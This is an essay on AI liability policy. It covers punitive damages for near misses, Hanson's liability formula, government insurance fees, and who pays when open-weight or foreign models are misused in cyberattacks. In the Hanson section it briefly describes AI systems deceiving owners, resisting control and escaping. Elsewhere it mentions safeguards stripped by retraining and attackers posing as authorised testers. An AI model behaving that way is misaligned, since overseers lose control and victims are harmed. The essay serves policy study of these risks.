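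Weil's main safeguard is the elasticity in the formula, which concentrates the damages on injuries that developers would normally prevent in ways that also reduce the larger risk. This works only if a court can tell which precautions reduce both. A filter and a deeper change in training might each halve deception, but the elasticity could be close to zero for the filter and close to 1 for the training change. Weil says he sees no strong reason to expect that the cheapest precautions against small harms will leave the large risk in place, but he lists this possibility among the ways his scheme could fail.

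A $50 billion bill would also give developers a much stronger reason to hide near misses. Fines for concealment are less useful here than in the earlier example of a $100 million incident, because a company that would lose everything by disclosing can't lose more by being fined. Criminal penalties for its managers might still deter concealment.

Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages companies from investigating dangers applies here. Under Weil's scheme, a test that revealed a 1% chance of catastrophe could multiply the developer's bill by ten if everyone had previously estimated 0.1%. Weil would have juries consider what the developer should have known as well as what it did know, so skipping an obvious test wouldn't reduce the bill. But developers would still have little reason to invent a test that nobody else has thought of.

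Large awards would at least encourage victims to sue. Hugging Face might have sued OpenAI if a court could award damages for the disaster that the same failure might have caused.

### Can a jury estimate one in a thousand?

Weil proposes estimating *N* by considering particular routes to catastrophe separately. For each route, evaluators would estimate the chance that the system was capable of following it, and the chance that a capable system would do so. If these chances were 10% and 1% for a $1 trillion attack on the power grid, that route would add $1 billion to *N*. The sum across routes is a minimum, since the evaluators may have missed some.

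The estimate of the risk has to reflect what a reasonable person would have thought when the developer trained or deployed the system. The jury learns from a near miss that something was wrong with the system, but the near miss also makes a catastrophe from that system less likely, because the developer will probably withdraw it. Weil wants evaluators to use the accident to decide which routes to catastrophe to examine, but not to change their estimate of how likely each one was.

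Each side would call its own experts, as in other technical cases. Ramakrishnan doubts that victims will easily find experts. Many independent evaluators used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them. Their organisations also rely on the developers for access to models.

Weil accepts that juries will make mistakes, but he told Filan that this matters little as long as they aren't biased in one direction. A developer responds to the average award it expects, so awards that are too high would offset those that are too low.

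This argument is weaker for very small probabilities, because people's estimates of them tend to be off by a multiple. Suppose the true chance is 0.1%, and a jury is equally likely to say 1% or 0.01%. If the correct award for a near miss is $50 billion, the jury would award either $500 billion or $5 billion, which averages about $250 billion, five times too much. A developer with only $50 billion, however, would pay either $50 billion or $5 billion, which averages $27.5 billion, about half the correct amount. Estimates that are equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low could therefore make a rich developer far too cautious and a poorer one too careless.

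Weil replies that regulators have to estimate the same risks with less evidence. But a regulator's estimate doesn't need to be as precise as a jury's. If a precaution costing $100 million a year would eliminate the risk of a $1 trillion disaster, it is worthwhile whether the yearly chance of disaster is 1%, 0.1% or just over 0.01%. A jury setting damages would have to choose among those figures.

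The law on fatal accidents creates another difficulty, because in almost every state a dead person's family can sue for what they lost, such as income, but nobody can sue for the value of the victim's life to the victim. If courts applied this law literally, a quick and painless extinction would cause no compensable harm, because no relatives would survive, and *N* would be zero. Weil doubts that a court would reach that conclusion, but he favors changing state laws so that damages include the value of life itself.

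### Limits on punitive damages

Weil would drop the usual requirement that victims prove malice or recklessness to win punitive damages. He thinks they could rarely prove either in an AI case, and he argues that ordinary damages can deter too little even when the defendant meant no harm.

In the 1990s, Shavell and the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky made a similar proposal, to base punitive damages on the chance that an injurer would escape paying, but courts didn't adopt it. Weil suspects that many lawyers see punitive damages as a way to express society's disapproval, which makes it odd to impose them on a company that did nothing outrageous. He therefore looks mainly to legislatures, although he told Filan that they almost never change the law to make suing easier. He hopes AI will be an exception, because a duty to pay for risks looks moderate beside proposals to ban advanced models. *Insuring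 emerging risks* (2025), a report on AI and American insurance, also recommends expanding punitive damages to deal with uninsurable catastrophes.

A legislature can't remove the constitutional limits on punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages in a case with $1 million in compensatory damages, and indicated that it would accept few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages. The ratio in Weil's clinical trial example is 200 to 1. A $50 billion punitive award for a near miss that did $10 million of harm would have a ratio of 5,000 to 1.

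Weil notes that some precedents allow high ratios of punitive to actual damages. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on actual damages of $19,000, and several justices considered how much harm the defendant's scheme could have done. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court explained that *TXO* concerned potential harm to the plaintiff, and said juries couldn't punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case, who would include almost everyone hurt by an AI catastrophe.

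Weil argues that a statute would give companies fair warning, which is one purpose of the constitutional limits, but this doesn't answer the objection in *Philip Morris*. He also proposes paying part of the damages into an AI safety fund. A patient who lost $100,000 then wouldn't necessarily keep the whole $20 million, but the developer would owe just as much.

### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson had already suggested something similar in *Foom Liability* (2023). "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than many people are, and he wanted a policy that would help a lot if the danger was real but cost little if it wasn't.

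He reasons that such a specific chain of events should have many near misses, in which a system tries to hide its plans or resist its owners and fails. He would make AI owners strictly liable for harms of this kind, require them to carry insurance, and set damages, *D*, with the formula

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*k*.

*H* is the victims' loss, while *M* and *F* are numbers that legislators would choose, with *M* above zero and *F* above one. The exponent *k* counts how many of eight conditions helped cause the harm:

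- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole other people's property.

Suppose *M* is $10 million, *F* is 4, and the victims lose $10 million. The damages are $1.28 billion if three conditions contributed to the harm and about $82 billion if six did. A jury wouldn't have to estimate the probability of extinction, but it would have to decide whether each condition applied, and each decision would change the award by a factor of four.

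Weil told Filan that the formula seems arbitrary. It weights all eight conditions equally, and some are matters of degree, such as how much a system was improving itself. His own formula measures the right thing, but nobody yet knows how to estimate its terms reliably. He would welcome a simpler formula that approximated his well, and says legislators could write such a formula into law.

Hanson's compulsory insurance would also restrict who could build advanced AI. A reply on the forum LessWrong, also titled *foom liability*, proposes requiring the most ambitious developers to carry between $10 billion and $100 billion of cover. Its author at first saw the idea as almost a total ban on advanced AI, but came to prefer it to any likely ban or pause. In today's insurance market, the requirement may in practice be close to a total ban.

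### The government as insurer of last resort

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes charging developers for the risk without waiting for a near miss. Trout objects to waiting because injuries closely linked to uninsurable risks may be hard to find, and courts' estimates would vary too much for developers to know what to fix. Companies might then find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety research.

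Under Trout's plan, any developer that trained a model above a certain size would have to join a government programme and pay a fee for each training run. The government would cover the disasters that private insurers couldn't. Trout argues that the government already bears much of this risk, because no government can credibly promise to leave disaster victims without help. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that a government that commits in advance can ask for something in return. It also notes that the American nuclear scheme has brought in slightly more money than it has cost the government.

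An agency would estimate the damage various disasters would do, and experts, including the developers' own, would estimate the probability of each in a regular survey. If the experts put the chance that a training run would cause a $1 trillion disaster at 0.1%, the developer would pay a fee of $1 billion.

Developers would want the survey to report low risks. Trout's remedy is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays people for giving answers that prove more common than respondents predicted. Suppose the survey asks whether the chance of disaster is above 0.1%, and also asks respondents to predict one another's answers. If they predict that 20% will say yes and 40% do, everyone who said yes earns a bonus. An expert who believes the answer is yes can take that belief as some evidence that others share it, and so expects yes to be more common than the group predicts. Answering honestly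 is then the best strategy, as long as most other respondents do the same.

Trout would recruit mainly independent experts, fine developers for colluding, and possibly ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. But developers could then exaggerate the risks, since their answers would affect only their rivals' fees. The method also rewards honest answers, but if honest experts are all wrong about an unprecedented danger, the survey's estimate will be wrong too. Trout has since acknowledged that a government agency would also struggle to price AI risks, because almost all the expertise is in the industry.

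The fees could also pay for safety research that developers choose together. Each developer would contribute to projects it found useful, and the government would add more when more developers contributed. Under the formula that Trout recommends, a project that received $1 million from each of five developers would end up with $25 million, while a project that received $5 million from one developer would get nothing extra. This would encourage research that benefits the whole industry, which liability does little to support.

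### Why the fee is closer to a tax

A developer would owe Trout's fee before any harm occurred, and even if none ever did. Nobody would need to sue, prove that a model caused an injury or show that the developer was careless. Trout says the programme can be seen as a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm their activity imposes on others.

Charging in advance is much more practical because far more companies can pay a fee of $1 billion a year than a bill for $50 billion. The fee costs the same on average as a 2% yearly chance of owing $50 billion. In the table above, a developer that can pay $5 billion expects to pay only $100 million a year for near misses. Under Trout's plan, it would pay the full $1 billion or not train the model. The plan also works for catastrophes that give no warning. The limits on punitive damages wouldn't apply, because the fee isn't a punishment for injuring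 someone.

The main difficulty is making the fee depend on how careful each developer is. Trout criticises the nuclear scheme because its fees for government cover depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so operators couldn't lower them by running it more safely. He recommends basing AI fees on computing power, adjusted for improvements in algorithms, which could create the same problem. Suppose two developers use equal amounts of computing power, but one has a 0.04% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster and the other a 0.16% chance. If the fee were based on their average risk, each would pay $1 billion, when the careful one should pay $400 million and the careless one $1.6 billion. To correct this, the survey would have to assess each developer's precautions.

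Weil prefers liability to a tax for this reason. He told Filan that a carbon tax works because every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, and because tracing one person's losses to another person's car would be practically impossible. He expects that two AI models of the same size can carry very different risks, and that victims can often identify the system that hurt them. He also argues that if officials could measure a model's risk accurately before its release, they could simply decide whether to allow it.

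Weil also objects to government cover, at least in the form used for nuclear power. Engineers know how to make a reactor safe, so regulators can enforce good practice while the public bears the remaining risk. Nobody yet knows how to make very powerful AI systems safe, so he wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. Trout could reply that his fee, if high enough, makes them bear it.

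If a disaster cost $1 trillion, the government could tax and borrow to compensate the victims, so the fee would pay for real insurance. If everyone died, the government couldn't pay anyone, as Trout acknowledges. For the risk of extinction, the programme is purely a tax, and its only benefit is whatever care or delay it prompts from developers beforehand.

A fee on training runs also lacks liability's advantage when legislators act late. It would collect nothing for a model trained before it took effect, whereas a law on near misses could still apply to that model's next accident.

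## Who pays when a model's weights are public or its developer is abroad?

Liability, insurance and fees only work if there is someone to bill. Suppose a Chinese company publishes the weights of a new model. Someone with no connection to the company retrains a copy to stop refusing harmful requests and posts it online. An attacker uses it to break into an American hospital's network and lock its records for two weeks. The hospital loses $100 million, and some patients get sicker because their treatment is delayed.

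The case is invented, but similar attacks have happened. Four hacking groups used Anthropic's Claude and the open-weight models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in attacks between May and August, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED story. One group targeted health care in Argentina and compromised at least 15 organisations. Senator Hawley has used the example of a crashed hospital emergency room to argue that the makers of a reckless AI product should be responsible for the damage, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

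### Four obstacles for the hospital

The attacker owes the hospital for the damage, but the hospital may never learn who the attacker was, and few criminals have $100 million that a court can seize. *AI Insight Forum* (Arnold, 2023), a statement to the US Senate, adds that liability does too little to deter people who already know they are breaking the law.

If the hospital turns to the developer instead, it has to prove that the developer's model contributed to the harm. CrowdStrike, a security company, could tell which models the four groups used because they had left their AI systems exposed on the web, which more careful attackers wouldn't do. In October, a China-linked group that CrowdStrike calls VAPOR PANDA worked mainly through DeepSeek but also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked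 group*. Even if the hospital identifies the model, the developer can blame the stranger who removed the safeguards and the criminal who used the modified model. Arnold warns that courts may treat either act as an intervening cause, which breaks the legal link between the developer and the harm.

An American court also needs jurisdiction, meaning legal power over the defendant. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a worker in New Jersey badly injured his hand in a British-made machine. The Supreme Court held that he couldn't sue the manufacturer there because it hadn't directed its business at New Jersey, even though an American distributor sold its machines. A developer that posts a model's weights online for anyone to download could similarly argue that it hadn't directed its business at any particular state. But Congress has more freedom than the states. In *Fuld v. PLO* (2025),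 the Supreme Court upheld a federal statute that let American victims of terrorism sue Palestinian organisations, holding that the Constitution limits federal courts less strictly than state courts in such cases.

Finally, the hospital has to collect the money. If the developer owns nothing in the United States, the hospital must ask a Chinese court to enforce the American judgment, and no treaty between the two countries requires the court to do so. A court in Wuhan did enforce a Californian judgment in 2017. But guidance from China's Supreme People's Court in 2021 lets courts refuse the part of a foreign award that greatly exceeds the actual loss, which could eliminate most of the punitive damages Weil proposes for near misses.

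The hospital must overcome all these obstacles to be compensated, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose it has a 50% chance of identifying the model, then a 40% chance of persuading a court that the developer is responsible, a 50% chance of establishing jurisdiction and a 20% chance of collecting. The developer would pay only 2% of the time. Suppose also that such attacks do $100 million of harm a year, and that removing hacking material from the model's training data would cost $8 million a year and halve the harm.

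| Legal position | Chance that the developer pays | Expected damages the precaution saves it each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No new rules | 2% | $1 million |
| The developer must accept American jurisdiction | 4% | $2 million |
| It must also keep enough money or insurance in the United States | 20% | $10 million |

The precaution prevents $50 million of harm in every row, but the developer takes it only in the last one. A law that brings foreign developers into court without ensuring that they can be made to pay may therefore change very little.

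### How far behind are open-weight models?

Developers beyond the reach of American courts matter more because the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber skills at six to seven months, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 leading the open-weight models. The two organisations use different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap has widened again. According to Epoch AI, the lag in general abilities has averaged four months since January.

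These estimates may understate how far open models trail closed ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers also found Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models at offensive hacking. However, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with the attacks. Even if the true gap in cyber skills is twice Epoch's figure, anyone will be able to download a model that matches today's best closed models at these skills in a little over a year.

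Most of the developers named here are Chinese. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published by the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours more American releases, calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open-weight AI. A liability law that applied only to American developers would miss many of the models it most needed to influence.

### Who is responsible for a modified model?

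The hospital's case depends heavily on how the law treats the stranger who removed the model's safeguards. The proposals and the EU's Product Liability Directive differ on this.

| Law or bill | Effect of a modification |
| --- | --- |
| AI LEAD Act | The developer escapes strict liability for harm caused solely by a deployer's "substantial modification" |
| Future of Life Institute's product bill | Whoever made a "substantial alteration" replaces the developer as manufacturer if the alteration caused the harm |
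| EU Product Liability Directive | Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer |

Under the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a modification is substantial if it changes the model's purpose or function and the developer hadn't "authorized or reasonably anticipated" it. Developers know that people strip safeguards out of public models, so the hospital could argue that the developer anticipated this. The developer could reply that its licence forbade the change and that this is enough to make it substantial. The bill's wording doesn't clearly settle who is right. The defence also leaves negligence claims open, so the hospital could still argue that publishing such a model was careless.

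The Future of Life Institute drafted its bill to close this loophole. A change doesn't count as a substantial alteration if the developer knew, or should have known, that releasing the model would make the change possible. The developer has to prove that the exception applies. A court would also consider whether the developer had tested how easily people could remove its safeguards by retraining the model. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, for instance by training the original and then making it more capable, each counts as a manufacturer. The hospital could sue an American company that had made a Chinese model more capable, even if it couldn't reach the original developer.

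### Bringing foreign developers to court

The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to name a permanent U.S. resident as their agent before making an AI system available in the country. The agent would accept legal papers for the developer, so a hospital suing a Chinese developer, for example, could avoid the slow process of delivering them in China. A public registry would list the agents. If a developer deployed a system without naming an agent, the attorney general could ask a court to stop it. The bill was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026, according to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation.

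An agent doesn't have to hold any money for victims. The ban on deployment is also much easier to enforce against a company that sells access to its model than against one that has posted its model's weights on a foreign website.

Access to the American market can still be powerful leverage. Chinese-made drywall damaged thousands of American homes in the 2000s, and one manufacturer, Taishan Gypsum, defied a court after losing a case. In 2014, a federal judge in New Orleans barred it and its affiliates from doing business in the United States until it took part in the proceedings. It returned to court the next year, and in 2019 it agreed to a $248 million settlement. The ban probably worked because Taishan or its affiliates wanted American customers. A developer that gives its weights away and earns its money in China would lose less from such a ban.

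### Suing someone closer to the victim

The AI LEAD Act lets the victim sue the deployer if the developer is out of reach. Its sponsors, Durbin and Hawley, say this covers developers that are insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise unable to be held to account. The deployer can then try to recover the money from the developer. Several states already have a similar rule for shops, which can avoid liability for a manufacturer's defect unless the manufacturer is bankrupt or can't be sued.

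The rule could still leave victims unpaid, because a court must dismiss an otherwise blameless deployer if the developer has joined the case, falls within the court's jurisdiction and is able to pay. Suppose a Chinese developer with billions of dollars in China names an agent and appears in court. Read literally, the bill would release the American deployer and leave the victim with a judgment that may be worthless outside China. Congress could fix this by excluding money that victims can't collect from the test of whether a developer is able to pay.

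The hospital may also have no right to sue, although its patients clearly do. The bill lets individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general bring claims but doesn't mention companies, even though it promises a remedy for harm to businesses.

The usefulness of a substitute defendant depends on how the attacker used the model. If the attacker used an American company's coding assistant built on the Chinese model, that company chose the model and could have tested it or closed the attacker's account. Making the company pay gives it a reason to choose a safer model or demand better safeguards from the supplier. This is one way liability in the United States could influence a developer in China, provided the developer wants American business customers.

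Cloud services that run open-weight models for customers are in a similar position. According to the Manhattan Institute, Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks can offer these models. Because the models run on the companies' own servers, the companies can watch for attacks and cut off customers. The Future of Life Institute's bill counts hosting as distribution, and each distributor could owe the full damages if its own conduct was a legally recognised cause of the harm.

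A website that only offers weights for download can refuse to host versions with safeguards removed, but it can't see what people do with a copy. A cloud company that rents out bare computing power may not know that its customer is running an AI model. Strict liability could drive such companies out of the business, as lawsuits drove DuPont out of medical implants, so a negligence rule suits them better. Under that rule, a company could be liable if it ignored a warning about an attack from its servers, but not if it had no reason to suspect anything.

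If the attacker ran the model on their own computers, the attacker is also the deployer, and no other party is involved between them and the developer. The AI LEAD Act would then let the hospital pursue only the attacker in the developer's place.

Patients can sue a hospital more easily than they can sue a model's developer. *Anne Arundel patients sue Luminis Health after cyberattack exposes medical data* (Gellman and Boteler, 2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that a Maryland hospital group failed to protect patients' information. Such suits give hospitals a reason to fix their software and keep backups, which may prevent more attacks than anything a distant developer would do. But they can also leave a hospital paying for a danger that someone else created.

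### Importers and free software in Europe

European law lists more companies that can be held liable in place of a foreign manufacturer. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, an injured person can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in Europe. If neither exists, the person can claim against a business that stores and ships the product. A distributor can also become liable if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and the distributor doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

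The chain of liability works well for a Chinese robot that arrives at a port, but less well for a Chinese model. A European company that sells software containing the model is itself a manufacturer, and one that resells the model may count as an importer. But if an attacker downloads the weights directly from a Chinese website, there may be no importer to sue.

The directive also doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a small model for research would normally be exempt. If a company then builds that model into a medical device, the company, not the university, is liable for the model's defects.

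Commercial developers are harder to classify. A company might give away its weights to attract customers for its paid service, and a court would have to decide whether the free release was part of that business. The legislators' explanatory notes describe free and open-source software as something people can freely use, change and pass on, so a model whose licence restricts its use may not qualify. These disputes would affect claims by injured patients but not by the hospital, which couldn't use the directive.

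The directive allows governments to compensate injured people through national funds, preferably without public money, when nobody can be held liable or the liable companies are insolvent. It doesn't require governments to create such funds.

### Insurance as a condition of entry

A government can address both jurisdiction and collection by requiring companies to have insurance before they enter its market. The United States does this for oil spills. Most ships over 300 tons can't use an American port without a certificate showing that the owner or a guarantor could pay for a spill. Claimants can sue the guarantor directly instead of pursuing a shipowner in another country.

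An equivalent AI law could require anyone selling access to a frontier model in the United States to have insurance from a company that American victims could sue. The law would apply equally to domestic and foreign models. In the hospital example, it would raise the developer's chance of paying from 2% to 20%.

When a model's weights are public, an insurer can test exactly what it is covering, because the published file, unlike a closed model, stays the same throughout the policy. But the insurer can't test every version that other people might make from that file. Specialist policies are also currently limited to about $50 million, which would cover only half of the hospital's loss.

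Ships also have to come into port, but a model can be downloaded, so a developer with no American sales could ignore the insurance requirement. American hosts would then have to buy the cover themselves or stop offering the model, which would make them more selective about the models they host. If 60% of the harm came through products and hosted services and 40% through copies that attackers ran themselves, the rule would at first cover only the 60%, and criminals would then have a reason to switch to running their own copies.

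The insurance requirement could also become a trade barrier. Officials who wanted to exclude Chinese models could demand more coverage than any foreign company could buy. That might reduce the danger from hosted models, but it would do so by banning foreign models rather than by making developers pay for risk.

### Should publishing weights carry strict liability?

Arnold suggested that Congress consider holding a developer strictly liable when criminals misuse weights that the developer published or let thieves steal. Anyone with the weights can remove the model's safeguards and strengthen its dangerous skills, and the developer can't take the weights back. Published software is also hard to take back. The creator of ARTEX, the attack tool that VAPOR PANDA used with DeepSeek, withdrew it in October because of misuse, but iTnews reports that copies still circulate, along with a commercial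 edition.

A developer that publishes its model's weights has to take its precautions before release, which is a strong argument for holding it liable for the decision to publish. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged senators in September to adopt strict liability for AI developers in general, according to Roll Call.

Closed models can also be misused. The four groups that CrowdStrike studied relied largely on Claude, often claiming that their attacks were authorised security tests. But Anthropic can close accounts and patch its models after an attack, and it is an American company that victims can sue.

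Defenders of open weights point to benefits that earn the developer nothing. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can adapt the models and researchers can work on them together. The Manhattan Institute adds that many companies can host the same model, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of the computing. A hospital's security team could use an open model to search its software for flaws without sending patient data to an outside company, while access to some of the best closed hacking models is limited to selected organisations. Since a developer earns nothing from most of these uses, strict liability could stop releases that do more good than harm.

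The other main objection is that developers would move their releases abroad. This is plausible given the figures from the hospital example. An American developer with the same model faces no problem of jurisdiction or collection, so it already expects to pay for 20% of the harm. Suppose strict liability raises the chance that a court holds a developer responsible from 40% to 90%.

| | American developer | Chinese developer |
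| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected payment on $100 million of harm under current law | $20 million | $2 million |
| Expected payment under strict liability | $45 million | $4.5 million |

If the law leads the American developer to stop publishing and its users switch to an equally dangerous Chinese model, victims suffer the same harm but can expect to recover $4.5 million instead of $20 million.

That conclusion depends on the Chinese model being equally dangerous. If the American release would have been six months ahead of every other public model at hacking, stopping it would delay a new wave of attacks by about six months. Strict liability therefore makes more sense for a release that goes well beyond what people can already download than for one that roughly matches it.

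Publishing model weights from China may also become harder. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in October, China's government proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list and required companies to register relevant exports in the meantime. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the draft would cover some models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, those with two trillion or more parameters, and those in the world's top ten. The draft would not restrict access through apps and online services, which could push developers to keep models on their own servers.

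The Chinese companies Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the offensive hacking skills of recent models, and Alibaba has withheld the weights of its latest flagship, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The timing suggests that pressure from Beijing influenced them, although they also had reputations to protect. The American government, meanwhile, may encourage developers to publish more models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

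The changes at Tencent and Moonshot are also some evidence that developers can make public models safer. Removing hacking material from the training data is harder to undo than teaching a finished model to refuse, because the attacker has to supply the missing skill. One Chinese safety researcher told Ding and Anderson that this approach balances cost and effectiveness well but isn't perfect. In a negligence case, a court could ask whether the developer took this precaution before publishing the model.

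Arnold recognised the danger to open research and suggested two compromises. Developers could apply for a safe harbour, which would legally protect those that met certain conditions, or Congress could limit strict liability to the largest developers. He also warned against holding developers liable only for stolen weights, because a company could then avoid liability by publishing its weights first. The Manhattan Institute proposes that leading developers publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests, in return for protection from antitrust law. That would support open research, but the protection would depend on passing the tests, not on whether the model later hurt anyone.

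### Careless businesses and anonymous attackers

Liability still works fairly well when a business in the victim's own country uses an open-weight model carelessly. Suppose a clinic installs a modified Chinese model to decide which scans a doctor should read first. The clinic never tests the model, and the model puts a patient with a brain haemorrhage at the back of the queue. The patient knows whom to sue, the clinic has assets and insurance, and the claim concerns the clinic's own decisions. Tran makes a similar point about a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. The company's liability is relatively clear, but the foreign developer's is unsettled.

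Insurers can also help by refusing to cover clinics that use untested models. If enough businesses needed a tested model to get insurance, foreign developers that wanted to sell to them would have a reason to provide one. Many everyday failures of open-weight models could fall into this group, since businesses use them for routine work.

Liability is hard to enforce against the person who attacked the hospital, and even harder to enforce against a foreign intelligence service. The VAPOR PANDA campaign targeted more than 200 organisations in under two weeks. Targets in one part of the campaign included 19 American organisations in fields such as medicine, defence and nuclear power, according to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*. If a government was behind the attacks, it could usually claim immunity from lawsuits.

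Protection against those attacks has to come from stronger defences or from controls that apply before a model is public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. A compensation fund could pay the hospital without anyone identifying the attacker or the model. Its money would have to come from companies that the government can tax, such as American hosts and developers. A Chinese developer with no American business would pay nothing, so the fund would give it no more reason to be careful with its next release.
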